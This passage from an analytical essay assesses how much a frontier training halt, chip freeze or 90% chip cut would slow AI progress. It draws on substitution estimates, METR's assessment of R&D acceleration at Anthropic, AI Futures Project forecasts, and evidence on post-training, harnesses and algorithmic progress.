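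Neither version is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so that estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changes the answer completely, and it would make no difference if this version described research correctly. The staff numbers also include people in sales and operations, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements.

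Even perfect data from those years might not settle the question, because almost all the researchers were human and companies that added people also added chips. Nobody observed what happens when labour grows a thousandfold while chips stay fixed.

Under the second version, a training halt that does not also freeze chips would let companies run more near-frontier experiments every year, because the largest legal run would stop growing while research compute continued to grow. If experiments are the bottleneck, this would ease it, at least for research aimed at the strongest legal model. Research aimed at a much larger run after the halt would still need larger tests.

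Companies could produce much better evidence. They could run the experiment proposed in the forum post, which gives research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how much progress they make. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies record how they divide computing power between uses and how they split research spending between capital and staff (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). They suggest that governments collect these figures confidentially, which might make companies less reluctant to share them. If AI labour became abundant and the value of an extra experiment rose sharply, that would point to a low σ.

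### Tom Davidson's reply

Davidson takes the bottleneck seriously but thinks economists' estimates exaggerate it. According to his note for Forethought, the estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives ceilings between 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, to argue that the loop would soon fizzle out. That value gives a ceiling of about six.

Davidson's first objection is that manufacturing is a poor guide. The studies behind these numbers usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many factors of ten. They also mostly measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of whatever they have plenty of, and the estimates rise. Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganise in the same way within days or weeks.

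The factory studies also count workers without measuring how good they are. In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as its best people instead of its median employee. Their median answer was six times faster. A model that chooses experiments better gets more out of each chip. This is a reasonable point, but it applies less to a halt that prevents better models than to the open-ended loop Davidson has in mind.

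Davidson also argues that C is the wrong thing to hold fixed, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version shows that this doesn't help if tests have to be close to the frontier, because better algorithms also make the frontier run more capable, and the tests have to keep up with it. Davidson again replies that algorithms kept improving as near-frontier experiments became rarer.

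He adds that progress needs only one route that isn't short of chips, such as careful extrapolation from small tests or better software around the model. The formula instead assumes that every route needs both inputs. Algorithmic research probably falls between these cases. Barnett found that a quarter of published innovations needed almost no computation to develop, but frontier developers still run very large tests before they trust a method.

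Davidson's weakest argument is that the ceilings look too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress less than tenfold, since they could improve every part of the process at once. He acknowledges that someone who believes experiments are the real constraint can accept a low ceiling.

Davidson himself guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. If so, bottlenecks would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but might stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Developers would need only a small fraction of that progress to offset a halt.

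### A year of faster progress at Anthropic

Until recently there was almost no measured evidence on any of this from inside a leading company. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

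METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

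*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed this evidence, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed what it was and wasn't able to discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the argument.

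Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, has estimated how much more labour a doubling in the pace of progress implies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times, because they are only one of the two sources of progress and training compute is not growing any faster. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at a faster rate, so her rough guess for today is a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

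This makes the first row of the table look unlikely. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, no amount of labour could have made research more than twice as fast. But the result hardly distinguishes σ = 0.83 from σ = 1, since a two- to threefold speed-up would need only about 4 to 12 times the labour at σ = 0.83. The comparison also assumes that experiment compute followed its earlier trend. METR's public statement is about training compute, and a company could have moved more chips to experiments without changing its training compute.

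Thomas Kwa, also of METR but giving his own opinion, looked at the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge. If coding used to take half their time and all their other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most have doubled their output of code. So either engineers can partly replace other work with code, or much of the extra code is worth little. A reader reported that faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. His argument also concerns swapping one kind of labour for another, which is easier to observe than swapping labour for chips.

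In the invented example, algorithms had to improve about 2.3 times as fast as usual to make up for frozen training runs, which is within Cotra's estimate of two to three times. If her estimate is right and Anthropic's case is typical, a halt today might at first slow progress only to roughly its pace before AI began speeding it up, not to a much slower one.

Progress probably wouldn't stay at the accelerated pace METR measured, because Anthropic was still adding chips and replacing its models with better ones at the time. Under a freeze, both would stop. Cotra points out that AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to hold the new pace. If the best available model stays the same, most of that increase in speedup has to come from running more copies.

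In the earlier example with β = 1, algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year. If research effort triples on the day of the freeze and then stays constant, algorithms improve about 4.8-fold in the first year, faster than the old pace. After two years the total improvement is 8.5-fold, compared with 12-fold at the old pace. These figures would be higher if they included the extra copies that better software allows. They also leave out possible large further gains from AI assistance, since Anthropic's engineers may not yet have learned to make full use of the models they have.

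A trigger based on research automation could also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Ege Erdil's doubts

Three weeks after METR's report, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the chess study that put r at 0.83. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software intelligence explosion, which he calls a software-only singularity. He defines it as software improving by many factors of ten before the loop fizzles out, while the pool of chips and the amount of real-world data stay roughly fixed. The result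 might be ten years of progress in six months.

He thinks the evidence is too thin to be highly confident in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do will then disappear fairly quickly.

METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up research, but it doesn't remove Erdil's doubt, because Anthropic's pool of chips was not fixed. Erdil could accept the speedup without believing in an explosion. His definition also includes data, which the formula leaves out. If data accounts for as much progress as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, R needs it as a third input, and the question becomes how far AI labour can replace data as well as computing power. AI researchers can filter existing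 text and write new training tasks, but they can't quickly produce years of records of people doing difficult work.

Kokotajlo's argument has a gap in the same place. Full automation would make labour abundant, but he and Erdil disagree about whether that could overcome a shortage of chips and data. So far, Kokotajlo has mostly intuition and trends from a period when both were growing. On the narrower question of whether a multi-year explosion could happen with a fixed stock of chips, Erdil's caution seems better supported.

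Even if Erdil is right, a halt can still fail. He doubts gains of many factors of ten, but research only two or three times as fast would offset a training halt if it kept that pace for as long as the halt lasted. Patel later wrote that both men thought the gap between their probabilities was fairly small, and that either probability was high enough for governments to need a plan.

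## Forecasts of how far a halt delays progress

A few forecasters have tried to estimate how many years various policies would delay AI progress. Two analyses, both built on the AI Futures Project's model, cover a freeze on the number of chips and the loss of nine chips in ten. A third covers slower growth. Nobody has published a model run for a training halt that lets experiments continue, but the equations behind these forecasts allow a rough estimate.

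### Freezing the chips early or late

The AI Futures Project's model gives dates for a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at software engineering that a leading company would rather lay off all its human engineers than stop using it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute this would take, then calculates when growth in chips, staff and AI labour would provide it. After that milestone, progress depends mostly on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, because the limited supply of chips soon restricts the gains from extra coding. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the typical professional.

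In a 2026 online discussion of Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres, one of the model's developers used it to simulate a freeze on all growth in training and experiment compute. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave these dates.

| Growth in training and experiment compute | Automated Coder | From there to superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years | 2031 |
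| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years | After 2044 |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years | 2035 |

The early freeze delays the Automated Coder by nine years, compared with one year for the late freeze. The late freeze slows progress more after that point, tripling the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

The developer also reconstructed the fourfold slowdown from the early freeze by hand. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and research staff about twofold, and the project expects these rates to slow to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. From interviews and surveys, it estimates that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, so a year's growth in compute raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55. Labour matters much less in this model. The project puts the gain from a hundredfold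 increase in coding labour at twofold, which the developer raised to threefold to allow for other research staff. On that basis, a year of hiring raises research effort by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2.

Chips provide about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the chip supply stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows towards 30% of the speed it would otherwise have had, and averages about half of that original speed over the first twelve years. Progress from larger training runs stops at once, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its original speed, as Habryka estimated, and three years of progress take about twelve. The calculation leaves out research automation, which would weaken the effect of the freeze, and the tighter chip shortage that automation would create, which would strengthen it. The developer thought that the two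 might roughly cancel out.

The date of a freeze matters so much because a freeze cuts off new chips but leaves existing ones running. Under the growth rates above, a company frozen at the start of 2029 has six to nine times as much experiment compute as one frozen two years earlier, and roughly twice the research effort. It is also only about 14 months of ordinary progress away from the Automated Coder, compared with more than three years for the company frozen earlier. Since research slows gradually after a freeze, the company frozen in 2029 makes much of that remaining progress before the compute shortage becomes severe.

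The table uses older forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. On Kokotajlo's new date, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come about 18 months before the milestone, close to the late freeze in the table, so it would probably gain a year or two instead of nine. On Lifland's new date, the same freeze would still gain most of a decade.

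The project's later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier. It gives most weight to a new measure, how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, though Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three. The simple extrapolation has no term for chips, so only the full model can estimate how a freeze would change the forecast.

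Several omissions affect the forecast of the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence:

- Until the summer of 2026, the model applied new algorithms without allowing time to retrain the AI that would use them. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training run, and progress after the Automated Coder comes out somewhat slower. The freeze run came before this change, so its four years may be too short.
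- The model leaves out AI that helps to design and build chips. Such AI would speed up the case without a freeze, so a freeze might gain more than the table shows.
- Lifland notes that companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer chips. The model leaves this out too, and a freeze would give them every reason to do it, which would shorten the delay.
- The figures for chips and staff date from December 2025, and one of the forecasters now expects more spending on chips than they imply. A freeze would then leave a larger stock running.

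METR's evidence from Anthropic raises a further doubt about the model. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress there, the model may underestimate what extra coding labour can do. Alternatively, AI may also be improving the choice of experiments, which the model counts separately.

The project's own forecasts differ widely. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumed no growth in training compute and estimated about one year from a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Within about a year of its publication, the project's newer model estimated four years or more for nearly the same interval. Kokotajlo has said he trusts the newer model's forecast of when the Automated Coder arrives more than its forecast of what follows.

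### Slower growth in chips

Whitfill and colleagues studied a milder change, in which a company keeps adding chips but more slowly because of limits on investment rather than a treaty. They used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on computing power up to 2030, which stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then falls below it. On the old trend, AI would succeed at month-long software tasks half the time in 2029. With the slower spending, it would reach that level in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress needed comes after the slowdown begins.

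Their forecast uses the equation for algorithmic progress described earlier and adds a link from effective compute to time horizon. They estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Together these give

growth rate of time horizon = 0.45 × [growth rate of C + (λ/β) × growth rate of E]

where C is training compute and E is experiment compute. If C and E grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of the horizon.

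The appendix version, which includes labour, uses the 1.6-fold yearly growth of OpenAI's staff. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Because the equation is linear, a complete freeze on chips would cut horizon growth by about 90%, and hiring would account for the remaining growth of roughly 10%.

That tenth could rise to roughly half of the old speed if AI did the research, even with no new chips, because labour growing tenfold a year grows about five times as fast as OpenAI's staff on a logarithmic scale. This estimate extends their appendix and assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments fairly easily, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates point in opposite directions on that question. It also assumes that labour keeps growing tenfold a year on a fixed stock of chips, which could happen only if each copy of the model came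 to need much less compute to run.

The main forecast from Whitfill and colleagues leaves out labour, and they acknowledge that it becomes inaccurate if a software intelligence explosion begins. It therefore assumes an answer to the main dispute when applied to a halt that starts after AI has automated research. It is more useful for the years before that, when people do most of the research and companies increase staff and chips at the same time.

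The past trend they rely on may already be weakening. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months, and Lifland every 4.5, instead of every seven. Unless computing power has also been growing faster, that suggests AI labour is already speeding up progress.

Davidson and Houlden forecast what happens once AI fully automates its own research, a case that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. They estimate a 60% chance that better software alone would then produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from chips and algorithms combined, so even the milder outcome would more than make up for the missing chips during the first year of a freeze.

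### Removing nine chips in ten

Proposals such as Krueger's would shrink the stock of chips instead of only stopping its growth. A later analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of an AI company losing 90% of the chips it uses for experiments, automated researchers and training. The median estimate was that progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This is relative to a company whose chips and staff are frozen on the same day, so the sixfold slowdown is in addition to any effect of the freeze.

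The usual formula, effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency, gives bad answers here. If a tenfold cut in chips means a tenfold cut in training compute, the company's best model suddenly becomes much weaker, although nobody has taken its weights away. If past training compute stays as it is, every new algorithm improves the FLOP that the company spent years ago, and the cut hardly matters. The analysis avoids both errors by treating training as something that accumulates:

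- yearly gain in effective compute = T × A
- growth rate of A = R ÷ A^β

Here T is the FLOP the company uses for training each year, A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A better algorithm now raises the value of only the FLOP used after its discovery.

If the company loses 90% of its chips, T falls to a tenth, and progress immediately slows to a tenth of its former speed. Research effort falls by less, perhaps 2.5-fold on the project's estimate, so algorithms improve faster than the model. Each FLOP of training then contributes more and more, and progress recovers until the model and the algorithms improve at the same rate.

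If N is the eventual slowdown, the equations give it as follows. To reach the same capability with a tenth of the training FLOP, and progress N times slower, the company must have algorithms 10/N times as good as its unrestricted counterpart. Better algorithms are harder to improve further, by a factor of (10/N)^β. Research effort is also f times lower. So N = f × (10/N)^β, or

N^(1+β) = f × 10^β

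With f = 2.5, N is 5 if β = 1 and about 6.3 if β = 2. If ideas did not get harder to find, N would be 2.5, because the company could make up for the missing training FLOP with better algorithms. If ideas got harder to find extremely quickly, N would be close to 10.

The median of six comes from simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, and most of the spread comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. The analysis treats training as one continuous run, but a company sometimes has to restart from scratch to use a new network design. Restarting is far slower with a tenth of the chips, so the real slowdown might be larger. The analysis also assumes that the company would cut all three uses of its chips equally. The company would probably protect the most important uses instead, which would make the slowdown smaller.

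Unlike a freeze, a cut slows progress by a similar factor whenever it happens. The factor is about five if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, and between 5.2 and 6 at different points afterwards. An early cut still adds more years of delay because there is more progress left to slow. If a frozen company would take four years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, a sixfold slowdown makes that 24 years. If it would take six months, because research has become very fast, the same slowdown makes it three years.

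A reader of the analysis had modelled an attack that destroyed 90% of the leading company's present and future computing power and damaged the supply chain. In this model, an early attack delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but an attack shortly before a company finished training it caused a delay of only about six months.

### Banning large runs and leaving experiments free

All three analyses model limits on experiment compute, which a training halt does not limit. In the earlier example of a company with 100 units of chips, using the idle training chips for experiments increased experiment compute by a quarter. By the AI Futures Project's rule, that adds about 9% to research effort.

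Each forecast can give a rough figure for a limit set at the frontier on the day the halt begins, if companies can still use every new algorithm in runs of that size:

- In the hand calculation for the early freeze, a training halt removes the half of progress that comes from larger runs but leaves algorithmic progress at full speed. Progress is then about two times slower instead of four.
- In the equation from Whitfill and colleagues, C stops growing and E does not. With λ/β at 0.95, the value they use, the time horizon grows at about half its former speed. In the version that includes staff, where experiments count for less, it grows at about a third.
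- The analysis of the 90% cut puts current algorithmic progress at perhaps tenfold a year. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, as in the invented example, a halt slows progress only about 1.6-fold.

A training halt delays progress least where algorithms are already improving fastest. If a halt slowed progress twofold, Kokotajlo's forecast of 18 months to the Automated Coder would become three years. Freezing the chips as well would cause a similar delay. Over longer periods, adding the freeze would delay progress more, because it slows research further each year and a training halt alone does not.

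In the run that froze growth at the start of 2029, the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence took about four years, compared with 1.33 years without a freeze. A ban on larger training runs from that date, with experiments still growing, would probably also lead to a time between those two. The full freeze delayed the Automated Coder itself by one year, and the ban would delay it by less.

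The effect of a limit far below the frontier is harder to estimate, because none of the runs separates the AI that does the research from the algorithms it discovers. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste improves as effective compute grows. But if the limit were a hundred times below the frontier and algorithms improved tenfold a year, companies could not legally train a better AI for two years. Unless post-training improved it, the old AI would have to do all the research until then, and its research taste would stay the same while the number of chips for its experiments kept growing.

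The project's newer version simulates the leading company's training run, so its developers could probably add a FLOP limit of this kind. So far they have presented this version as a way to test policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, policies that would include inference floors. To model a training halt, they would also have to assume how much post-training can improve an old model's research taste, and that assumption could matter as much as the limit.

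## Whether better algorithms can improve AI without a frontier training run

Developers can apply many new algorithms without a frontier training run, either to the models they already have or to new models small enough to be legal. Other algorithms help only in larger models. Existing models might still discover these during a halt, but nobody could legally train the large models that would use them, so the discoveries would not improve the AI doing the research. People who expect a halt to break the research loop assume that all new algorithms are like this.

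### Further training of an existing model

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has come close to testing how far post-training can take a fixed base model. It took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on a large body of code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the resulting model scored 61.3% on the company's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Two leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 58.2% and 63.9%.

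Cursor built this benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained the model with the same tools the benchmark uses. On a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% Moonshot reported for the original model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes further gains from the same Kimi checkpoint, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

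Cursor used a lot of computing power to build Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, says in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total training compute. At that ratio, a developer who starts from a base of 10²⁵ FLOP finishes at 4 × 10²⁵. A limit on all the FLOP behind a model could prevent this, as could a separate limit on post-training like the one in the treaty draft. Cursor also doesn't seem to think that one base model is enough, since it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI when it released Composer 2.5.

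Reasoning models show a broader gain for much less computation. They are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve relating pretraining computation to benchmark scores, then calculates how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match its reasoning counterpart. OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on hard science questions. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation.

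Estimates for other pairs of models ranged from no gain to about a hundredfold, and scores on about a tenth of the benchmarks barely improved. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Longer thinking made its answers 10 to 20 times as long, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between letting the model think longer and running more copies of it.

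The two and a half years after GPT-4 came fairly close to testing a halt that caps training compute at the frontier. Most leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, yet beat it on coding and search. Progress in capabilities also sped up. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the group's capabilities index rises by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

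This is strong evidence that a limit at the frontier would leave much of the loop working. It is weaker evidence about a freeze on chips, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Part of the speed-up was also a one-time gain. Post-training had used about a hundredth as much computation as pretraining, so companies could triple it with little effect on the total. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that post-training computation was growing perhaps tenfold every four months and that this couldn't last much more than a year. A halt that begins now would therefore leave less room for such increases than one in 2024 would have.

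### The software around a model

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let the model act. Improving the harness, also called scaffolding, requires no training, and AI can already do it. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the harnesses of several models. This raised scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 percentage points on average. The weakest model gained the most, going from 53% to 97% on one benchmark.

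*Harness-Zero* (2026) found a similar pattern. When an AI agent acted as the harness, using an improved set of methods, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average across three benchmarks rose from 61% to 78%. That was slightly above the 76% that the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored with a plain harness. GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 84% with the better harness.

Some gains of this kind are not real improvements. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that some developers search for a better harness on the same benchmark they use to report its performance. Others get higher scores partly by using more inference on each task. Neither practice would necessarily make a model a better researcher.

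The gains from better harnesses also seem to shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. GPT-4o scored between 23% and 39% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73% and 78%. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose harnesses with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. Neither company's harness produced a significantly longer time horizon. The test may understate what the companies' harnesses could achieve with tuning, because they are built mainly for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks run unsupervised.

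A harness can affect how much computation an agent uses much more than how often it succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models with three harnesses and found differences of up to 40-fold in tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. With a fixed stock of chips, the token savings are probably worth more to a research team than the higher success rate, because they let the team run more agents.

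AI agents can improve a model through both its harness and post-training. In *SIA* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 study how OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempts a task, then either rewrite its harness or adjust its weights through reinforcement learning, and repeat. This small research loop involves no frontier run, but the agents are improving a different model, so they don't get better at the research themselves.

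### More copies on the same chips

Better algorithms can also make it cheaper to run AI at an existing level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of that fall, and algorithms account for the rest, about a threefold gain each year. A company that kept this up could run three times as many equally able agents on the same chips after one year and nine times as many after two.

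A halt would make part of the efficiency gain from better algorithms harder to get. Some of the gain comes from faster software for running existing weights, which a halt doesn't affect. The rest comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. Developers could still train many of these smaller models under a limit on training compute, but perhaps not the largest.

Companies could also keep buying chips that are better at inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If better algorithms also tripled the capacity to run agents each year, the number of agents could grow about 14-fold a year.

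At the middle value used earlier for how well thinking replaces experiments (σ = 0.83), ten times the labour makes research about 2.8 times as fast. This route adds workers to the loop without making them better.

### Abilities that nobody has found yet

All these estimates come from a period when companies replaced their models quickly, typically changing base models within about a year and releasing a new post-trained version every few months. Eliciting a model's full capabilities takes time, and companies have had little reason to spend it on a model they will soon retire.

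In an online discussion, one researcher argued that nobody can set an upper limit on what today's models could do. As an example, the researcher said nobody knows how to disprove that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the computation used for pretraining, could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Most people who worry about AI risk would reject that claim. The researcher thinks the last language model people explored thoroughly was BERT, a 2018 Google model that thousands of researchers worked on for years. Reasoning training became public only in late 2024, and developers may have missed other equally useful methods.

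One reply to this argument was that careful tests and past trends could narrow the range. Someone else pointed out that METR had spent a lot of effort tuning its harness on its own tasks, and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better post-training. That suggests better harnesses are unlikely to bring unexpectedly large gains, but it is weak evidence about post-training.

The argument shows how little anyone knows about whether existing models have great hidden ability. A halt would create the conditions for finding out, because if companies couldn't replace their base models, their best engineers would spend years on the ones they had. Chipmakers similarly turned to multi-core processors only when their older way of making chips faster stopped working.

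### How a limit wears out

Developers can also train new models below the limit. The middle column of the next table shows how long a legal run takes to match today's frontier, using the earlier formula, log(F/L) ÷ log(g), with a limit (L) of 10²⁴ FLOP and a frontier run (F) of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column shows how low regulators would have to set the limit after five years to keep legal models no better than those a 10²⁴ FLOP run produces today.

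| Speed of algorithmic progress | Years until a legal run matches today's frontier | Limit needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the threefold rate (1.3-fold a year) | 16.8 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Threefold a year | 4.2 | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Double the threefold rate (ninefold a year) | 2.1 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The first row roughly matches where the AI Futures Project's reconstruction ends up many years after a chip freeze, if AI doesn't speed up research. The last row is close to Cotra's estimate for research with today's AI assistance. The limit in that row would be less than half of what the experiments for the original transformer paper used.

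A fixed limit thus gets weaker even if nobody cheats. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, separates two effects. Legal runs in monitored data centres may become able to produce dangerous models, which regulators can prevent by lowering the limit. Clusters too small for anyone to monitor may also become able to produce them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that better hardware increases computation per dollar about 1.3-fold each year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the cost of training a given model falls nearly fourfold a year. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

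To lower the limit, regulators need to know how fast algorithms are improving, and they would usually find out from a model that somebody had already trained. If they revise the limit once a year, it could be too loose by a year's worth of progress before each revision.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, which means a legal run would match today's frontier after 2.6 to 6.6 years. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who includes post-training, guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rises when the training budget stays the same, which is the closest equivalent to a limit at the frontier. Its lowest and highest estimates differ 16-fold.

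Measurements of algorithmic progress can easily go wrong when they compare only two models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

MIRI's figure of about 20-fold measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers repeat an existing capability with less computation. A halt would affect this kind of progress unevenly. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and beat a model from seven and a half months earlier that had taken about ten times as much. The Qwen model would be legal under the treaty draft's limit. A commenter who thought MIRI's method unreliable, partly because developers train newer models harder for the tests, still forecast a nearly 13-fold gain for the following year.

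Small models catch up quickly partly because they can learn from a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training computation. But Epoch AI notes that distillation mostly gives more people access to an existing level of ability, while other improvements raise the best level anyone can reach.

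During a halt that leaves today's best models running, legal models could learn from them and approach their capabilities within a year or two. After that, the legal models would have no better model to learn from, and progress would probably fall back towards a slower rate.

The 4.2-year figure therefore probably overestimates how long it would take before many more developers could build a model like today's best. But it may underestimate how long the loop would take to get a better AI researcher, because a legal model that only matches an existing one adds nothing new. Developers would also miss gains that appear only in larger runs, which is why the earlier estimates at fixed scale were seven to ten years.

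### Training each generation anew

Even if a limit allows new models, each one takes time to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much training time would slow a loop in which AI does all the research.

The note starts from a rough estimate that AI software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. This assumes that twice as many chips can train a model of the same size twice as fast.

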